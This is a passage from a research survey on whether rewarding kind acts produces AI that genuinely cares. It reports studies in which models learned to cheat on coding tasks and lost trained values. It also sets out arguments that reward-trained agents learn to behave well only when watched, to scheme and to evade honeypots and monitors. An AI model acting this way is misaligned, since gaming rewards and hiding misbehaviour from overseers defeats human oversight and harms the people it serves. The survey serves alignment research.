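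Khursheed and colleagues first rewarded the models for answering harmful requests that were disguised in a particular way. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests and the character-trained models to 60%. After 120 steps there was almost no difference. Continuing to reward the models for following the constitution on other prompts slowed the change, but the rate still reached 65%. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm resisted about as long, so that rule does not explain the resistance.

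A second experiment trained the models on multi-step coding tasks in environments that rewarded cheating. On one set of tasks that nobody can pass honestly, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat. Devoting about a quarter of each training step to questions about the constitution didn't reduce the cheating, even though some of those questions were about gaming a metric. The questions were single exchanges, and what the models learned from them didn't carry over to long coding tasks.

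The trained values survived better outside the behaviour that earned the reward. Some short writing tasks can be gamed in a similar way, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful". Even after the coding experiment, the character-trained models still cheated on these tasks about half as often as the original model. After the first experiment, lying increased in the original model but barely in the others. The preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived both experiments, but the preference for America often faded, even when the training did not reward the opposite preference.

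The character-trained models produced an argument that their rules didn't apply before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. They still had the rules but applied them to fewer cases. If a model trained to be kind were then rewarded for pleasing people, it could similarly come to treat flattery as kind.

Training a model to break one rule can also change behaviour that the training never covered, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model that learns to write insecure code may start giving harmful advice on other subjects. Tice and colleagues cite *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and others, as evidence that this can happen in realistic post-training. They consider inoculation prompting and adjusting the model's internal activations the best defences. In inoculation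 prompting, developers tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is wanted in that context, so that it is less likely to spread. Tice and colleagues' own documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent the spread.

Khursheed and colleagues found almost no extreme misalignment of this kind in any of their models, but harmful actions became more common in a simulated workplace test. The spread of misalignment therefore seems to depend on the model or on how it learns to cheat.

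Good behaviour may spread in a similar way. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI report that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the areas trained on, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Khursheed and colleagues add that these models resisted later harmful fine-tuning better than a comparison model with the same amount of training. This is encouraging for training kindness with a reward, though a model that resists pressure may not keep its traits through a long period of training on something else.

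### Why the studies disagree

Khursheed and colleagues suggest that values last when later training doesn't reward their opposite. This fits several of the favourable results. The post-training used by Tice and colleagues had little to do with the choices they tested. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), the effects of training on constitutional documents persisted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness, which pushes in much the same direction. But a lack of opposition can't be the whole explanation, because the preference for America faded without any. A reward can also work against a value unintentionally, as in the coding runs of *Helpfulness Hurts*, where nobody set out to reward indifference to animals.

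The tests also measured different behavior. Tice and colleagues offered two options, one clearly the responsible choice, so the question itself reminded the model of the value. ANIMA gives credit for raising an animal's interests when the user hasn't asked about them. A model could lose that habit and still choose the kinder option when given the alternatives. Seawell and colleagues suggest that later training may have suppressed the compassion rather than destroyed it. If so, a direct question about the horses' suffering might bring some of it back, just as the charter came back in conversation but not in the assignments.

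The studies also differ in how much they trained models on the value, with 3,000 texts in one and more than 5 billion tokens in another. The amount probably matters, but Baines and colleagues, who tried up to 1 billion tokens of mid-training, found that it affected behaviour less than the mix of fine-tuning examples did.

Researchers also disagree about whether explaining the reasons for a rule helps. Li and colleagues found that models given the values behind their rules were less likely to reinterpret those rules for convenience. Khursheed and colleagues compared constitutions with and without reasons and found little difference. But the reason they gave for each rule was that it served American interests, which gives a model little ground for avoiding harm unrelated to America. They also tested the models after rewarding them for breaking the rules, which Li and colleagues did not do.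 Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

The most useful result for developers may be one that needed no mid-training. In Baines and colleagues' experiments, models that had never read about the charter fully learned the five demonstrated clauses from fine-tuning examples in which following the charter meant passing over the cheapest crew. The equivalent for kindness would be to include post-training examples in which the model gives the kind reply even though it is slower or less convenient than the alternative.

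## Whether rewarding kind acts produces an agent that cares

Post-training examples in which kindness is inconvenient can rule out a model that values only efficiency, but not one that gives kind replies because they get good ratings. Caring about people and wanting to look caring lead to the same behaviour whenever somebody is checking, so they earn the same reward. The reward alone therefore cannot determine which of them an agent learns, and more data of the same kind won't solve this identification problem.

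### A carer and a performer

Suppose two delivery robots are trained with $\lambda = 0.5$, so that helping somebody earns 1.5 if the software records the benefit, and driving on earns 1. One, the carer, helps because people need it, and the other, the performer, helps because it expects credit. If a camera records all 100 spills that each robot comes across, both help every time and both earn 150.

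Now suppose the camera misses ten of the spills and the performer can tell which. The carer still helps everyone and earns 135. The performer drives past the ten people the camera misses and earns 145, so training favours the performer. The company could remove this advantage by dropping unrecorded encounters from training, along with any task reward earned in them. Both robots would then earn 135, so training would again favour neither.

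The performer's one handicap is that it must work out whether its help will be recorded. If it puts the chance at $q$, helping is worth $1.5q$, and it helps only when $q$ is above two thirds. If looking for the camera takes a tenth of a step at each spill, the performer loses 10 steps over 100 spills and its advantage disappears. An agent that cares about people doesn't need to check, so concern may be the easier motive to learn at first. The performer's handicap shrinks as it gets better at judging when it is being watched.

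### Penalties and detection

Penalties for unkind acts have the same weakness. Suppose the robot gains 1 by cutting through someone's flower bed, and the company finds out 1% of the time. With a penalty $F$, the shortcut is worth $1 - 0.01F$ on average, so only a penalty above 100 deters the robot. If the chance of detection is $d$, the penalty must be above $1/d$.

With a penalty of 150, the shortcut is worth −0.5 and the robot stays on the pavement. If it discovers that driving through at night halves the chance of detection, the shortcut is worth 0.25 and the robot takes it. When detection is impossible, no penalty can deter it. A robot that gave half weight to the owner's loss of 3 would also value the shortcut at −0.5, but would do so both day and night.

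Penalties this large can also discourage helping when the software makes mistakes. If it mistakes one act of help in 200 for theft, a penalty of 150 lowers the average reward for helping from 1.5 to 0.75, and the robot stops helping. The robot also learns slowly from rare penalties, since a robot that takes the shortcut 20 times has an 82% chance of never being caught.

Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world, which in his view covers almost every reward function in the literature. He argues that under such a reward, punishing an agent for lying is indistinguishable from punishing it for getting caught. Because no monitor catches everything, training only sometimes reinforces "follow the rules" but always reinforces "follow the rules unless I can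 get away with it". Byrnes expects the agent to learn the second rule and eventually to scheme, pretending to be cooperative while looking for chances to do something very harmful.

Developers can set honeypots, which are traps that look like chances to misbehave unseen, and punish an agent that takes one. Byrnes doubts that this would change what the agent wants. He imagines a prisoner who has been harshly punished for several escape attempts. During a riot the guards die, the front door is open, and a bus is waiting to take the prisoners to a country that won't send them back. The man would probably leave, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail without removing his desire to escape. Byrnes still recommends honeypots as a check on an agent, but not as the main way to give it good motives.

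Byrnes also answers the objection that an agent should learn "follow the rules" first because it is simpler than the version with an exception. He replies that learning algorithms already handle exceptions when these predict reward. For example, a program that plays Pac-Man can learn to avoid ghosts except when they turn blue. Another objection is that AI assistants could help people monitor the agent as it becomes more capable. He grants that this might stop misbehaviour from growing gradually, but argues that the assistants would still miss some cases and the agent would still want to avoid being caught. He thinks a reward model trained on many labelled examples has the same problem, because an agent that can fool people can also fool a model of their judgements.

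For present-day systems, the weakest step in Byrnes's argument is his claim that an agent must sometimes break rules to learn to want to follow them. A language model starts reinforcement learning with habits from human text. If it never tries a secret unkind act, training can't reinforce one. Byrnes says his argument isn't conclusive, since reinforcement learning often fails to find the strategy that would earn the most reward. He applies it mainly to hypothetical systems that learn as the human brain does, and to future language models if they get most of their competence from reinforcement learning. He thinks the language models of 2025 did not.

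### Goals that fit the training by accident

An agent can also learn a goal that involves neither people nor ratings. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on a computer game that rewarded them for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers later moved it, the agents still jumped over the obstacles competently, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training. Agents missed the coin less often if it had been placed randomly in some of their training levels.

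Language models did something similar in the experiments of 2025 and 2026. For example, Tennant and colleagues' model cooperated even when this lowered the joint score. Baines and colleagues showed with trading models that a model's starting point can determine which motive it learns when the training examples fit both. This result bears directly on the identification problem, but the starting point mattered much less under reinforcement learning.

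Designers can also reward the wrong thing because of their beliefs about what helps. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they think will lead to it. A designer who believes that people feel better when they talk about their troubles might reward a model for getting them to talk. The model could then come to value the talking without caring how the person feels. It wouldn't be faking kindness, but it could keep questioning someone who wanted to be left alone.

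### Four reasons to expect no kindness

In *Niceness is unnatural*, Nate Soares (2022) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives four reasons to doubt that training would lead to kindness, even if designers aimed for it. He is responding to the suggestion that minds which grow up among other agents, and benefit from treating those agents well, will commonly come to care about them. Supporters of this view point out that people are good at spotting those who only pretend to care, and that sociopaths haven't taken over the human population.

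His first reason is that kindness helped our ancestors form alliances and raise more children, but other traits could have done the same. An agent could earn trust through a record of honesty, by having a mind that others can inspect, or by merging with its allies. The performer is a simpler example, since it gets the benefits of kindness without caring. One could reply that designers choose the training situations and can make some of these alternatives unavailable. For example, a chatbot can't merge with a customer, but it can still learn to please customers without caring about them.

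Soares also argues that human kindness has many adjustable details, including how far someone adopts another's goals, how long their patience lasts, what sorts of cheating they notice, and how they protect themselves from exploitation. An agent with different settings might not be kind in any sense we would recognise. For example, power corrupts people in familiar ways, but an AI might have an unfamiliar weakness that nobody knew to guard against. But people also differ in these details, and many of them are kind. His argument therefore depends on how small the range of acceptable settings is, which he doesn't try to measure.

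A third reason is that an AI's mind may be built differently from a human's. People probably understand others with the same machinery they use to understand themselves, so imagining someone else's pain can easily cause them some pain too. An AI may have nothing that corresponds to pain, or may model people quite separately from itself. Soares gives this as an example of how minds can differ, not as proof that an AI must lack empathy. Carauleanu and colleagues' overlap training might partly make up for this difference.

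Finally, Soares thinks an agent might reason its way out of whatever kindness it had. It might notice that it is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera, and not to distant people it can't see. It could resolve the conflict by becoming kind to everyone or by dropping the kindness. He compares this to someone who enjoys being snide about opponents but has a small doubt about it, and gives up the habit after reflecting on it. Reflection makes that person kinder, so his argument shows that reflection can change values greatly, but not in which direction.

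Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, expects less change from reflection, though he is also pessimistic about AI. An agent that wants to cure cancer will normally want to keep that desire, because losing it would make a cure less likely. Likewise, an agent that firmly wanted people to be well would try to keep wanting that. Soares's concern applies better to an agent whose kindness is a loose set of conflicting habits, which may be what training on separate kind acts produces.

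Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case in 2025 in *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare kindness to swimming. A submarine moves through water well without quite swimming, and an AI may solve the problems that kindness solved for us in some other way. They suggest that kindness may have depended on our ancestors living in tribes where they couldn't easily deceive each other or keep track of exactly who was related to whom. They add that evolution is so unpredictable that even a second run with primates might not produce kindness, and that training by gradient descent works very differently from evolution.

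### How rare is a little kindness?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, has disputed this in an exchange with Soares. He finds it quite plausible that an AI would care at least slightly about what weaker agents want. He argues that people do, even when the weaker agents can do nothing for them in return. People kill cows for food but wouldn't kill them for no reason, and he thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources helping weak creatures get what they want. Since humans are our only example of an intelligent species, he thinks it strange to be confident that an AI would have less than a millionth of even this concern.

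Much of the disagreement is about how the contingencies combine. Suppose ten independent features of a mind's history might encourage kindness, and each has a 10% chance of arising. The probability of kindness is one in ten billion if it needs all ten features, and about 65% if any one is enough. Christiano thinks human kindness came from many factors that each added something, so other minds would probably have some such factors of their own. He adds that AI systems learn by imitating people, and do well in training when they treat people kindly. He also accepts that training would remove kindness if it went on long enough in situations where kindness was a serious disadvantage.

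Soares replied that even a small concern for people's preferences could take many forms, and that most would not be good for us. An AI might grant people their wishes, and only the most careful people would wish for things that left them alive and well. It would also have to decide what a baby prefers, including whether the baby prefers to grow up. Soares also doubts that humans have the kind of concern Christiano describes. He thinks that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would be more likely to teach it about friendship than to give it what it wanted.

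Christiano's claim is also weaker than it may sound. A robot on a pavement that devoted a millionth of its time to other people would help somebody for one second every 12 days, which would be hard to distinguish from indifference. That much concern might matter if an AI controlled enormous resources and needed only a reason not to destroy people, though Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about one half.

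### Reward as a way of building habits

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alexander Turner (2022) argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that people who worry about trained agents pursuing reward are worrying about the wrong thing. If you enjoy a pizza with friends, your brain strengthens thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby". You don't usually come to value the reward signal itself, because you weren't thinking about it at the time.

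Turner applies this to a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The training strengthens habits of recognising rubbish, picking it up and putting it away. If the robot later discovers the button, it has no particular reason to press it, because doing so would only teach it to press the button more often and put away less rubbish. He compares this with people who avoid addictive drugs because their existing values count against becoming an addict, even though the drugs would give them a great deal of reward.

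Turner and others developed the idea into shard theory, according to which values are many separate influences on decisions, each built up by reinforcement in certain situations. On this view, an imperfect reward might still produce care. If a robot is focused on someone's distress when it receives a reward for helping, training could strengthen a concern for distressed people, even if the reward left out some cases and was wrong in others.

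But training reinforces the performer's thoughts in the same way. If the robot helps while thinking "somebody is watching", training strengthens that thought. Turner removes one reason to expect an agent obsessed with reward, but on his account the result depends on what the agent was thinking before the reward arrived. He acknowledges this when he recommends that designers concentrate on growing good thought processes inside the agent.

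In a note added in 2023, Turner also limits his claim to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which don't search through predicted futures for the one with the highest reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a reply from the writer Gwern, who argues that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do treat reward as their target. Turner has since withdrawn an argument that assumed an agent would form its values before it knew anything about reward. A language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning starts, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to become a model's main goal without deliberate encouragement.

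*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when reward-seeking would prevail over other motivations. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough variety can compensate for a low initial probability of such reasoning. An agent can practise picking up dropped shopping only when someone drops some, but it can practise working out what will score well on every task. Turner had noticed the same possibility. The result comes from a toy model, but it suggests that varied training, which designers use to prevent narrow habits, may also encourage reward-seeking.

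Whether varied training encourages kindness should depend on which tasks it includes. Training would reinforce a general concern for people in every task that affects someone, from comforting a user to warning a stranger about a loose kerb. It would not do so on a mathematics problem, where wanting a high score still works. If most of a model's reinforcement learning consists of problems with no people in them, variety is more likely to favour reward-seeking than care.

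### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes thinks people escape the problem because some of their rewards depend on what they think as well as what they do. Besides the sympathy reward described earlier, he proposes an "Approval Reward", which is positive when someone we admire is paying attention to us and seems pleased, and negative when they seem displeased. We can also trigger it by imagining what such a person would think, which is why people take pride in following a rule when nobody is there.

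In a person, imagined approval is itself a reward, so the wish to be honest doesn't depend on any particular lie coming to light. A trainer can't get the same effect in a robot by secretly pressing a reward button whenever it follows a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to come to want to be noticed following rules. Christiano has said that if normal people were helping some creatures and found that the creatures disliked how they were being helped, they would try another way. Byrnes agrees, but attributes this to approval reward and wouldn't expect the same response from an agent without it.

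In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) considers how to build such rewards into an AI. Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because an agent that only wanted people to feel good might strap them to tables and give them heroin. Approval reward could counteract this by making the agent want to respect people's choices. Developers might supply both by finding the AI's internal concepts of human emotions, labeling them, and connecting them to the reward. The AI would watch videos of people to develop sympathy, and talk to real people to learn to value their approval.

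Much of the essay is about what could go wrong. The AI might feel nothing for people, waste its sympathy on objects, or behave well only while it might get caught. Byrnes considers whether his own honesty depends on fear of being caught. When tempted to lie, he pictures somebody finding out, which suggests that fear is part of his motive. Yet he also worries about being caught in lies that wouldn't upset anyone, and doesn't much mind annoying people by disagreeing when he is confident he is right. He concludes that he is honest mainly because he takes pride in being honest. He thinks motives of this kind could survive even if an AI became far more powerful than people, but that this wouldn't happen automatically.

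He also worries that an AI rewarded by a particular person's approval would learn to win it by any available method. He argues that seeming honest is probably easier to learn than being honest, because how an agent comes across affects the other person's immediate reaction, and a predictive system learns to anticipate that reaction. He therefore prefers to build on something the AI would already enjoy. An AI that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things might come to admire others who explain things truthfully, and then take pride in doing so itself. He calls this a "crazy and convoluted solution" and doesn't claim to know how strong each reward should be.

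Rewarding an agent for its thoughts also moves the identification problem inside the agent. Suppose a detector gives the robot 1.5 whenever it thinks "this person is better off", whether or not the camera is on. The robot now has a reason to help off camera. But if it could have that thought while driving past without helping, it would get 1.5 for the thought and 1 for the delivery, or 2.5 in total. The detector works only if the robot can't easily deceive itself, and reinforcement learning would reward it for learning to do so. In his essay on behaviourist rewards, Byrnes admits that he hasn't explained exactly how his pessimistic argument fails for rewards that depend on thoughts. He also notes that one such reward, for curiosity, makes an AI harder to align.

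### Starting from human text

Language models may not need any of this machinery, because they first learn to predict what people write. Human text is full of examples of people helping others for those others' own sake, so a model may start post-training with something like care already available. This is the most hopeful reply to Soares, since a model could learn the many details of human kindness from text without human ancestors or a human brain. Christiano makes a similar point about imitation, and Tice and colleagues' results show that documents alone can change which of two options a model prefers.

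Byrnes agrees that language models behave to some extent as though they had an approval reward, and that they learned this by imitating people. Pessimists answer that such behaviour is fake or fragile and will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes says he doesn't know who is right, partly because he doesn't expect language models to develop into the kind of AI he is most worried about.

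Byrnes is more definite about what could erode the behaviour. In ordinary RLHF, developers limit how far training can change the model, and most of its abilities come from pre-training. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can change a model much more, and Byrnes notes that models trained this way have often lied and cheated. He expects the good influence of human text to weaken as developers do more of this training.

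Suppose a model starts out acting from care in 90% of encounters and as a performer in the rest, and training changes these shares as it would any other choice. If ten spills in 100 go unrecorded, the performer earns 0.1 more per spill on average. By a rough calculation, at the learning rate used earlier for the robot that unlearned helping, the share of care would fall to 50% after about 1,300 spills. If the company dropped unrecorded encounters from training, the share would on average stay at 90%. A good start therefore matters a lot if later rewards are neutral between the two motives, but it only delays the loss of care if they favour performing.

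Pretraining text also includes people who act kind for their own benefit. They flatter their bosses, give to charity for the publicity, and write about others who do the same. A model that has learned to imitate all of this can act kindly out of care or out of self-interest, and which motive it uses may depend on the situation that post-training resembles. That situation could be a conversation with a friend or an interview with an examiner, since both could call for a considerate reply.

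### Observations that would help to decide

The simplest test of whether a model cares is to compare its behavior when it believes someone is checking with its behavior when it believes nobody is. If it is less kind when it believes it is unobserved, its kindness is at least partly a performance. If it is equally kind, it may care, or it may suspect a test. Passing many such tests also doesn't rule out rare cruelty. A model with no lapses in 300 trials probably lapses less than 1% of the time, but a model that would do something cruel in one case out of 1,000 has a 74% chance of passing all 300.

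Researchers could also put reward and welfare in open conflict, for example by telling a model that the answer that would help the user will get a low score. Turner has said it would count against his view if a published result showed ordinary reinforcement learning producing a system that tries to influence the reward signal itself and that, more than 70% of the time, chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task unrewarded. Finding a clever way to pass a test would not be enough, because the system might still be pursuing the task as the reward defines it.

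Varying the training would test some of the other positions. If reward-seeking became more common as the tasks became more varied, while the total amount of training stayed the same, that would support the model in *Physics of RL*. If kindness faded steadily as developers did more reinforcement learning on problems that involve no people, that would support Byrnes's claim about dilution. To test whether human text is essential, researchers could remove most descriptions of kindness from a model's pre-training data and then reward the model for kind acts. If it became broadly kind anyway, Soares would have to explain why. If it learned only the rewarded acts, that would support those who credit human text for a model's kindness.

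Testing the argument about reflection requires a different experiment. Researchers could give a model time to notice that it treats a visible person better than a distant one, then ask it to settle on a consistent policy for its future actions. Those actions would matter more than its statements, because Baines and colleagues' models kept endorsing a charter they no longer followed.

The most direct evidence about a model's motives would come from inside the model. If researchers could find where it represents the chance of being observed, they could lower that estimate and see whether it still helped. They could then do the same with its estimate of how much the other person would benefit. A model that cares should respond mainly to the change in estimated benefit, and one that is performing kindness should respond mainly to the change in the estimated chance of being observed, even if the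 two had behaved identically throughout training.
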